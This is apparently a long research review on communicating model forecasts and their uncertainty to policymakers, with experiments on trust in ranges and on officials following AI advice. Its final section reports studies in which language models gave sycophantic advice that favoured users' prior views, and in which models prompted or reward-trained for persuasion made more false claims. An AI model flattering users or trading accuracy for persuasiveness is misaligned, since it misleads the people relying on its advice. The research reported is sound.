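Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, report what the same 27 people thought of the graphs and numbers they had used. The vast majority asked for simplicity before the interviewer raised it. The usual choice was a line graph with the past on the left and possible futures on the right, often with a horizontal line marking the number of intensive-care beds. Interviewees wanted the same vertical scale on graphs that readers would compare, and the same format every week. In Canada, curves that ran off the top of the graph at first made officials doubt the modelling, but confidence grew as later data matched it.

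Officials in many countries also understood scenarios well when modellers presented them as options, with one curve for each. But the UK Inquiry received evidence that people kept mistaking scenarios for forecasts, and one of Hadley and colleagues' own interviewees warned that "graphs are always seen as a prediction by non-modellers". An official may find a set of options useful for planning and still misjudge how likely any of them is.

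Interviewees in Uganda and the UK said policymakers grasped doubling times more easily than the reproduction number. The doubling time directly measures how fast an epidemic is growing, but working that out from the reproduction number also requires knowing how long each generation of infection takes. If the reproduction number is 1.5, infections double about every eight and a half days when a generation takes five days, but about every five days when it takes three. Even so, Patrick Vallance's notes record that Boris Johnson struggled with doubling times.

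All of this concerns what people say they understand. The researchers did not test that understanding by showing people a graph and asking questions about it, but they recommend doing so.

### A range or a single number

Interviewees disagreed most about how to present uncertainty, which all of them called the hardest thing to convey. Many modelling teams stopped showing a central estimate because officials fixated on its exact value. "We refused to show anyone a median!" said one interviewee. A French team emphasised the high and low estimates instead. New Zealand's modellers chose to draw 10 to 15 simulated epidemics on one graph, and Australia's did something similar. After seeing such graphs regularly, Australian policymakers could tell from the spread of the lines when a week's forecast was especially uncertain.

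Drawing only a few simulations can, however, leave out the worst outcomes. If a team picks ten at random, there is a 60% chance that none is among the worst 5%. With 15, the chance is still 46%. A minister who takes the highest line for the worst case may therefore be too optimistic, unless the modellers deliberately include an extreme simulation.

Many of the people receiving the advice wanted a narrower range of estimates. Decision-makers in Hong Kong said wide intervals confused them and asked for estimates they could act on. Advisers in New Zealand complained of "crayon diagrams", with ranges wide enough to have been drawn with a crayon. In South Korea, officials who saw several estimates during the Delta wave asked, "We are going up or going down?" The modellers switched to a single best-estimate curve for the Omicron wave.

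The two sides were not fully separate, since the New Zealand advisers worked in the same system as the modellers who drew the simulations. Officials also were not always asking for false precision. Someone deciding whether to open another ward needs to know whether demand will exceed the number of beds, and a range of 50 to 300 patients does not answer that directly. Australian forecasters therefore added a table with the probability that demand would pass a given threshold. This probability is a single number that still conveys uncertainty, and statisticians can check its calibration.

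A threshold probability is harder to defend for a scenario, because the modellers may not have agreed on how likely its assumptions are. The South Korean question also sometimes can't be answered, because the reproduction number is too close to 1 to tell whether infections will rise or fall. A single rising or falling curve hides this from the official who asked.

When interviewees were asked about their biggest mistake, one said they had let policymakers claim more certainty than the models supported. Others cited the public use of worst-case scenarios to justify measures, or leaning too far towards the pessimistic outcome. Another had underestimated deaths. These answers do not show a consistent bias that a simple rule could correct.

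### What local leaders used models for

Of the 44 North Carolina leaders, 19 discussed models as an input to their decisions, including some who explained why they had not used them. The other 25 did not necessarily ignore models, because the interviewer raised the subject directly in only some of the interviews and dropped it when people did not recognise what a model was, even after hearing examples.

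Those who used models did so mainly to prepare. Four used them to allocate scarce supplies and staff, and others to estimate when hospitals would fill up or how bad the worst case might be. Some acted more cautiously when projected demand exceeded what they could handle. One health official said a hospital chief executive had relied on a University of Washington model when lobbying the governor for a stay-at-home order.

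Several leaders described models as a "gut check" on what they already believed. Such a check is useful only if leaders would act differently when a model's results contradict their beliefs, and the interviews do not show whether any of them did.

Leaders doubted the models' assumptions and data, and how well they reflected local conditions and behaviour. A county health director said state-level models were little help when her county's numbers were moving in the opposite direction. Leaders also disliked conflicting results because they had to give the public a consistent message, although three deliberately consulted several models. Some wrongly assumed that a model must treat everyone as obeying the official rules, such as wearing masks. Modellers can assume any level of compliance, though they need evidence to choose one.

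Modellers said they often lacked that evidence. *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making* (van Kleef, Van Bortel and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2023 survey of members of a European research consortium about 66 of their own modelling studies, from 11 institutions in France, Belgium, Italy and the UK. Relevant data were missing for 40 of the studies. The most common gap, in 23 studies, was in up-to-date information on how often people met, and another 12 reports of missing data concerned attitudes and behaviour. The data were usually missing because nobody had collected them. The sceptical leaders and the modellers agree on this point, and more elaborate models would not solve the problem.

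Use of models was already low in a 2015 survey of US public health practitioners, reported in *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018). Of the 39 who replied, 46% used models in their work and 21% spoke directly with the people who made them.

### Use and influence

In the UK survey, 41% of respondents said they had "minimal involvement" in policy decisions, and 15% called their involvement "highly influential". The European modellers, who were asked a different question, sound more confident. They said that 51 of their 66 studies had supported official recommendations, but a scientist can supply the evidence for a recommendation and have no part in the decision. British advisers also had a reason to report little involvement, since they regarded deciding as the ministers' job.

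Van Kleef and colleagues compared the modellers' answers with a database of policy documents, which contained 121 citations of the studies in 103 documents from 17 countries and from international bodies. Only 34 of the 66 studies had been cited, so at least 17 of the 51 that the modellers said had supported official recommendations did not appear in the database. The modellers may have overestimated their influence. Citations are a useful check on their claims but do not measure influence, because an adviser can change a minister's mind in a meeting that produces no citation, and an official can cite a study to justify a decision already made.

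Among the UK respondents, 82% called the range of scenarios they had considered at least reasonably broad, and Edmunds said, "We have tried to cover the main policy options". He later told the UK Inquiry that the modelling group had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail in March 2020. Both statements can be true, because the survey took place a year into the pandemic, when the group had modelled far more options. But a general question about breadth would not reveal that an important option had been missing in the month it mattered most. More worryingly for anyone who relies on a combined estimate, 79% said the different models generally shared similar assumptions.

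Low response rates leave even simple percentages uncertain. About seven of the 46 UK respondents called themselves highly influential. The true share of those emailed would be 4% if none of the 128 people who did not reply would have said the same, and 78% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the responses alone don't show where in that range the true share falls. People who don't reply may also differ from those who do. For *Following the science?*, researchers invited 84 scientific advisers in five European countries and interviewed 21 between December 2020 and April 2021. Three more agreed but withdrew because they feared that readers would identify them. Many others sent automatic replies saying they were busy on advisory boards, so the study probably missed some of the most heavily involved advisers.

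Willing participants are easier to find for later interviews, but their accounts depend more on memory. Hadley and colleagues spoke to people up to four years after the first decisions, when people knew which warnings had come true. The UK survey avoided much of that hindsight, but one respondent said they were too tired of the whole process to be objective about it.

The wider literature has the same gap. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response* (Rao, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) screened about 4,000 articles for evidence of how useful models had been to decision-makers in outbreaks. It included 33, none of which assessed usefulness objectively. In 31 of them, modellers described their own work. Only two presented the views of decision-makers, including the North Carolina study.

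None of these studies recorded what officials intended to do before they saw a model, so none can show that a model changed a decision. A government could find this out with little effort by asking officials to write down their preferred option and reasons before and after a modelling briefing. An inquiry would then have a record from the time instead of recollections from years later, though the record could embarrass ministers who changed their minds.

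## Experiments on communicating uncertainty

Modellers and officials who argued about whether to show ranges were largely guessing how readers would react. Randomised experiments can test such guesses. Researchers randomly assign people to see either a number alone or the same number with its uncertainty, so they can attribute a difference between the groups' average answers to the wording.

The best-known guess is that people trust scientists less when scientists admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments in Britain with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000.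 Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the estimate alone and 4.31 with the range, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust fell to 3.51 with the verbal statement. The table combines the four online experiments and gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings vary.

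| Compared with the number alone | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of 0.15 is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw only the number will trust it more than someone who saw the range about 54% of the time, when 50% would mean no effect. For the verbal statement, the figure is 65%. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range seems precise enough to stop readers from taking an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. In their experiments, a single word such as "estimated" did not reduce trust, because it did not make readers think the number was any more uncertain.

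The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of an article on unemployment saw only a rate of 3.9%, while others also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers had chosen to click a survey link, and they already trusted the statisticians more than most people in the online experiments trusted their sources.

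In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. The wider range did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain. People apparently learned from the range that the number was uncertain, but not how uncertain. They may have had no way to judge the width because they did not know what a normal range for unemployment looks like. Readers of an epidemic forecast have the same problem, and the width of the range may be the most important information in the forecast.

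### Covid figures and forecasts

Someone could in principle establish what unemployment was last quarter, whereas an epidemic forecast is uncertain partly because the future is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of number early in the pandemic.

Their first study had 10,519 participants in 12 countries, who read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement detectably reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. The results varied little between countries, but the range reduced trust in the number more in South Korea, where officials had asked their modellers for a single direction.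 The researchers could not explain this difference.

The second study used real figures from Imperial College London. In May 2020, 2,309 people in the UK read either an estimate of the past week's deaths, about 555 a day, or a forecast for the coming week, about 591 a day. Some of those who read the forecast also saw its range, from 371 to 1,081. Seeing the range did not reduce trust in the number or its source, or make the forecast seem more uncertain. Although the top of the range was nearly three times the bottom, people who saw it rated the forecast's uncertainty at 3.94 on average, compared with 3.99 among people who saw only the central figure.

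That makes the small effect on trust less reassuring, because a range that readers ignore can hardly damage their trust but can't inform them either. Kerr and colleagues reasonably recommend numerical ranges because they are honest and reduce trust only slightly. A health ministry that also wants people to prepare for 1,000 deaths a day would have to tell them that separately.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator, so participants had no history with the source. Kerr and colleagues cite a contrary result, in which people shown a range for future Covid deaths reported less trust in scientists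 generally than people shown one number.

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants in a group of earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected uncertainty to reduce trust most among people whose existing beliefs the evidence supports, since it weakens a message they wanted to hear. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern for immigration figures, but they had compared people by whether they liked immigration, not by whether the figures matched their beliefs.

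How people respond to uncertainty also depends on its source. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts had a negative effect of 0.12. The second result gives some support to SAGE's practice of publishing one agreed view, but the effect is small and was measured in study participants rather than ministers, who need to hear the dissent.

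Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, before anyone could find out whether the number was right. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a trial of Covid vaccine announcements, compared a confident one that gave a single figure for effectiveness with one that gave a range and explained the uncertainty. It concluded that confidence can help at first but does damage later if the evidence did not justify it. An adviser who judged a message only by the first day's reaction would therefore learn to sound too certain. Gretton and Mastroianni, who work on behavioural science for the Canadian government, also advise health officials to consider the long-term effects separately from the short-term ones in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025).

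### Climate negotiators and 30 models

Experiments with policymakers are much rarer. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues ran one at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris (COP21), where they interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries (*COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, 2017). About half were negotiators.

The interviewers first asked how likely it was that, if countries kept their current pledges, the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100. The median respondent put the chance of staying below 2°C at 8%. The conference where the interviews took place later adopted a goal of "well below 2°C". The interviewers then specified a path for global emissions, showed what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again. Each person saw one of three charts, chosen at random. The simplest had a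 box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean. The next added a dot for each model outside the box, and the most detailed had a dot for every model.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, mostly by a small amount, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. The average gap between the policymakers' probabilities and the models' fell from 0.41 to 0.32, on a measure where zero means the two sets are identical. The policymakers' second answers were still closer to their first answers than to the models' probabilities.

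Bosetti and colleagues repeated the main parts of the experiment with 113 business students who had prepared for months to play negotiators in a simulation. The students' first answers were similar to the policymakers', but the students were less confident in theirs. They also moved further towards the models, and 25% adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly. The students are the study's closest comparison with the public, but they were not typical of it, because their average age was 25 and they had received months of briefings.

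Negotiators' answers stayed further from the models' results than other policymakers' answers did. Negotiators may have hesitated to give an answer that conflicted with their country's position. They may also have doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question and let that doubt affect their answers, although the interviewers had told them to take the path as given.

Giving one's own view some weight can be reasonable. An earlier version of the paper called adopting the forecast "the rational thing to do" for anyone without special knowledge. The published version acknowledges that people who knew about controversies over the models could reasonably trust their own judgement more. The spread of the 30 models is also not a true set of probabilities, because all 30 could share an error. The experiment shows that policymakers' views were hard to change, but it does not establish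 how much those views should have changed.

The most detailed chart worked best with policymakers. Compared with the simplest one, it made them about 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move a given answer closer to the models, depending on the analysis. This offers some support to the pandemic modellers who drew many simulated epidemics on one graph. But when the researchers measured the overall gap between policymakers and models, the chart's advantage was not statistically significant, and among students it made no detectable difference. The best chart for students may therefore not be the best for ministers.

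### Whether officials use the width of an interval

The climate experiment varied how the range looked, while Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, varied how wide it was. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank offices and workshops. About 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, 40% worked for aid agencies, and 39% were researchers.

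Respondents first gave probabilities for how much a programme would raise school enrolment. They then saw two invented study results, randomly set above or below their expectation, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, and gave their probabilities again. A confidence interval is a range of true effects that fit the study's data reasonably well.

Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs, says how much weight a new result deserves:

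k = (prior variance) / (prior variance + variance of the new result)

The revised estimate moves a fraction k of the way from the old estimate to the new result, where k is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the old estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. Suppose an official expects a rise of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 4. If the study's 95% interval runs from 3 to 5, its standard deviation is about 0.5, so k is 0.8 and the official should now expect 3.6. If the interval runs from 0 to 8, the standard deviation is about 2, so k is 0.2 and the official should expect 2.4. Someone who ignores the interval will give the same answer in both cases.

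Vivalt and Coville conclude that their respondents were relatively insensitive to the width of the intervals. In one analysis, respondents gave results with wide intervals about 0.12 too much weight compared with results with narrow ones. In two other analyses, the difference could have been due to chance, and in one of those it was in the opposite direction. The answers were also noisy. Only 55% of the calculated weights fell between 0 and 1, meaning many respondents moved away from the new result or past it. The evidence that officials neglect interval width is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the paper's summary implies.

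The same people did respond to the width of the intervals when they had money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. When the intervals for cash transfers extended 5 points either side of the estimate instead of 2, respondents gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. They seem to have noticed and disliked the imprecision, even if their stated beliefs did not fully reflect it.

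Policymakers began with more optimistic expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how policymakers, aid workers, researchers and a sample of online workers handled the intervals. Across the groups combined, people tended to revise their expectations more when results were better than they expected than when they were worse. If ministers treat epidemic forecasts the same way, they will react too little to alarming ones, but the study did not include epidemic forecasts.

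A follow-up game with online workers produced clearer evidence about interval width. Players could spend up to 100 tokens on a study result that would help them guess a programme's effect. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. Players offered 22 and 17 on average. When the game described the same precision as a sample size, they offered 26 and 15, which is closer to the Bayesian amounts but still far from them. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although both contained the same information, apparently because they took the higher percentage as a sign of a better study.

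In a practice question about temperatures, officials and researchers moved their answers further towards the data when they saw more statistics about it. More detail made the evidence more persuasive, as it did with the dots in Paris. That helps if the evidence is good, but a detailed chart of a bad forecast could be just as persuasive.

### "Likely" and "high confidence"

Advisers often use words from a fixed scale instead of numbers. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "unlikely" at most 33%. The panel rates its confidence in a statement on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the evidence for it and how far experts agree on it.

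The panel needs both scales because the same probability can be held with high or low confidence. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best guess, but it deserves low confidence. When SAGE occasionally wrote that it had "high confidence" that hospital admissions were rising, a minister could not tell whether this meant a high probability, strong evidence or both.

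Van der Bles and colleagues note that a large body of research shows people differ considerably in what they take words like "likely" to mean. These differences can change decisions. Suppose an emergency ward is worth opening if the chance of a surge is above 70%. An official who reads "likely" as 85% will open it and one who reads it as 60% will not, yet both can truthfully say they followed the advice.

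One remedy is to print the numbers beside the word. The psychologist David Budescu, who also worked on the Paris experiment, and his colleagues tested this in 2014 with members of the public in about two dozen countries. People took the climate panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones.

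Policymakers can still make errors when they express probabilities as numbers. The policymakers in Paris marked their answers on a scale that combined words and numbers, and only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so Bosetti and colleagues had to rescale the rest. The total is easy to overlook when marking a scale, and other professionals make the same error. But a minister who believes that two mutually exclusive outcomes each have a 60% chance will misjudge the risk, however carefully advisers choose their words.

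### Doubt about the model itself

An interval from a model usually shows only how much the outcome could vary if the model is right. It leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, for example because it is based on the assumption that people will not change their behaviour. Kerr and colleagues distinguish "direct" uncertainty about a number from "indirect" uncertainty about the evidence behind it, and note that communicators typically express the first as an interval and the second as a list of caveats.

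A model's 95% interval can omit the chance that the model itself is unsound. Suppose the interval contains 95% of outcomes when the model is sound but only 50% when it is not, and there is an 80% chance that the model is sound. The probability that the interval will contain the outcome is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. The gap between stated and actual coverage can be much larger, as it was for most single models in the US Scenario Modeling Hub.

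Showing several models side by side, as the most detailed Paris chart did, reveals some of this doubt because readers can see the models disagree. But experts may still underestimate how wrong they could be. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions of the pandemic's size, urges experts who forecast publicly to treat broad ranges of outcomes as plausible.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports that many experiments have tested how people react to intervals, but few have tested deeper uncertainties that are hard to quantify. In two UK experiments, described in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave some people a persuasive message and others a balanced one that disclosed the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. The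 balanced message did not undermine trust, but it differed from the persuasive one in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of admitting that the evidence is weak.

Doubt about a model is the hardest kind to quantify, but in the experiments, simply stating that uncertainty exists lowered trust most consistently. A team whose past forecasts have been scored can quantify part of the doubt by reporting how often its intervals contained the actual outcome. A team with a new model of a new disease has no such record, so it has to choose between a vague warning that may lose it some trust and an interval that is probably too narrow.

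### From a survey to a cabinet meeting

The online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues took about 12 minutes each, and the BBC survey took two minutes. Participants read one number, once, from a source most of them had never dealt with, and had no decision to make. Ministers in March 2020 had to choose within days between a lockdown and the possible collapse of hospitals, and answer publicly for the result. We cannot tell from a small effect on a seven-point trust scale whether a wide interval would have made ministers act sooner, wait for better data or pick whichever end of the range suited them.

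Ministers also rarely read a forecast alone. A chief adviser explains it, colleagues argue about it, and an opponent may later quote the upper limit as if it were a prediction. Discussion could correct some individual errors. Vivalt and Coville cite earlier studies in which group deliberation, training and decision aids had some success in improving how officials revised their beliefs. But discussion could also make their judgments worse if the most confident person dominates, and the Paris policymakers who were surest of their views tended to change them least. The surveys also lack repeated exposure, although Australian policymakers learned to read the spread of simulated epidemics by seeing it regularly.

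The officials in these studies were volunteers, and those at the development banks' workshops had come to learn about evaluating programmes, so they probably took evidence more seriously than the average official. Few were senior, though Vivalt and Coville argue that such people matter because they brief senior officials.

Researchers can run experiments on real decisions. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues report two experiments they ran with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. One measured how much local policymakers would pay to learn research findings. In the other, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters help to collect taxes, supplied template letters, and examined whether the towns then used them. Reminder letters are cheap and easy to stop sending, so even this experiment provides little evidence about how a cabinet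 would treat an uncertain forecast when delay could lead to deaths.

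## Experiments on following AI advice

In the Paris experiment, most policymakers stayed closer to their own first answers than to the climate models. Critics of AI advice usually fear the opposite, that officials will follow a machine when they should not. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. To show that people follow advice because it comes from a machine, a researcher has to give one group advice from a computer and another group the same advice from a human, with evidence against the advice available to both. Without the human comparison, it is possible that people would follow the same advice from anyone.

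### Civil servants and police officers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not differ significantly between algorithmic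 and human advice, so the prejudice affected how people used advice in general.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but they showed no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal. Officials may differ from the public in other ways, or may have guessed what the experiment was about.

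These results do not show that people resist bad machine advice, because a group advised by an algorithm and a group advised by an expert may follow the advice equally often and still both follow it too often.

Dutch police officers also trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested their responses to a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, software that uses past data to anticipate crime. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust. Officers who judge advice this way may well catch a faulty recommendation that conflicts with their experience, but they are unlikely to catch one that repeats their own mistake and may reject a correct one that contradicts a prejudice.

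Language models could make this worse, because they tend to agree with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including whether to support public policies. In all 30, the model's advice was significantly more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical, and it favoured the participant's initial inclination. An official who responds to such advice as the police officers did to theirs will follow it readily and may mistake it for independent confirmation of their own view.

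The teacher and police experiments both involved tools that do one job. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that findings about such tools carry over poorly to general-purpose language models. A risk score is either well calibrated or not, and an official can compare it with evidence that contradicts it. A written analysis can omit that evidence, and it can mislead as a whole even if every sentence is true. Relins and Birks did not test this in an experiment, but their argument is a good reason to test language models separately.

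A randomised trial of public-sector work, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), tested generative AI on two tasks. On the document task, people with generative AI produced work of 17% higher quality and finished 34% faster than a control group. On the data task, the quality of their work was 12% lower and they were no faster. The trial graded the finished work, so it does not show whether people accepted wrong output or used the tool clumsily. Participants wanted more training in writing prompts. Either way, to avoid the drop in quality, an official would have had to know in advance which task the tool would make worse.

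### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Advisers and officials should say so when they lack the evidence to answer a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI changes how often people decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Few online texts describe such details, so the language model used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

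In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. To rule out technical faults, the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people and pre-recorded wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of all questions that people declined or answered correctly.

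| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence ratings (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment reminders (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
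| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. People with AI were also much more confident. Participants without AI or payment got 28% right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, while those with AI got 10% right and rated it at 76. A confidence rating is not exactly a probability, but the people without AI had a roughly accurate sense of how much they knew.

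In the experiment with reminders, payment slightly reduced requests for AI advice, from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Payment also increased people's willingness to decline by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken this effect.

Under the payment rule, it paid to answer only if the chance of being right was better than even. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, paid participants still got 79% of the questions wrong, answered 14% correctly and declined 7%. That works out to an average loss of 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for paid participants without AI.

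The researchers conclude that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that someone had picked the questions to make the AI fail. A person whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to expect it to be right again, and so to answer rather than decline. Nobody has yet tested whether people decline as rarely in this task when the AI is usually correct. If they do, many of the extra answers will be better than declining.

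The experiment most closely resembles a government's position at the start of a new epidemic. An adviser that has been reliable on familiar questions then has to answer one on which there is little evidence, and its answer is as fluent as before.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Wrong film trivia persuaded people although nobody had designed it to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate attempts to make models persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which side to argue and compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

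They also randomly varied the instructions. An instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. One to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than storytelling, moral appeals or any other technique they tried. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

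The researchers checked the claims with another language model that could search the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Across conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. When OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

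Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The commercial version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

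False claims do not seem to persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, persuasion rises with the number of claims, and a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That works out to six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

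The loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Training the open-source models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion unchanged. The researchers had also instructed the models to take a side, whereas a ministry would normally ask for analysis. But a department that chose the AI advisor its officials found most convincing would select much as the reward model did. The officials would probably also notice how many facts each answer contained, but in these experiments the number of facts was a poor guide to how many were true.

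A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. In a government, a junior official is more likely than a minister to have such a conversation, so the minister may read a memo by someone whose opinion the model has already changed.

### Rejecting good advice

People also often ignore good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, review earlier research in which professional forecasters used algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In a field study of three radiology departments,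 specialists in two stopped using the AI's output because it took too much work to reconcile with their own reading.

Researchers can measure how much weight people give numerical advice by how far they move from their first estimate towards it, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Vivalt and Coville did this with study results. An official who expects 100 applications, hears a forecast of 160 and revises the estimate to 120 has given the advice a weight of one third. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically give one another's advice about this much weight, although averaging the two opinions would usually be more accurate.

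In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgement. Weighting all three opinions equally would give the same result, so the figure alone does not show that they deferred too much.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people follow an AI's advice more often if it sometimes declines to give any. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change the choice. The control group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and on two of the first six decisions they saw only "No advice available." The researchers compared how often people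 in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

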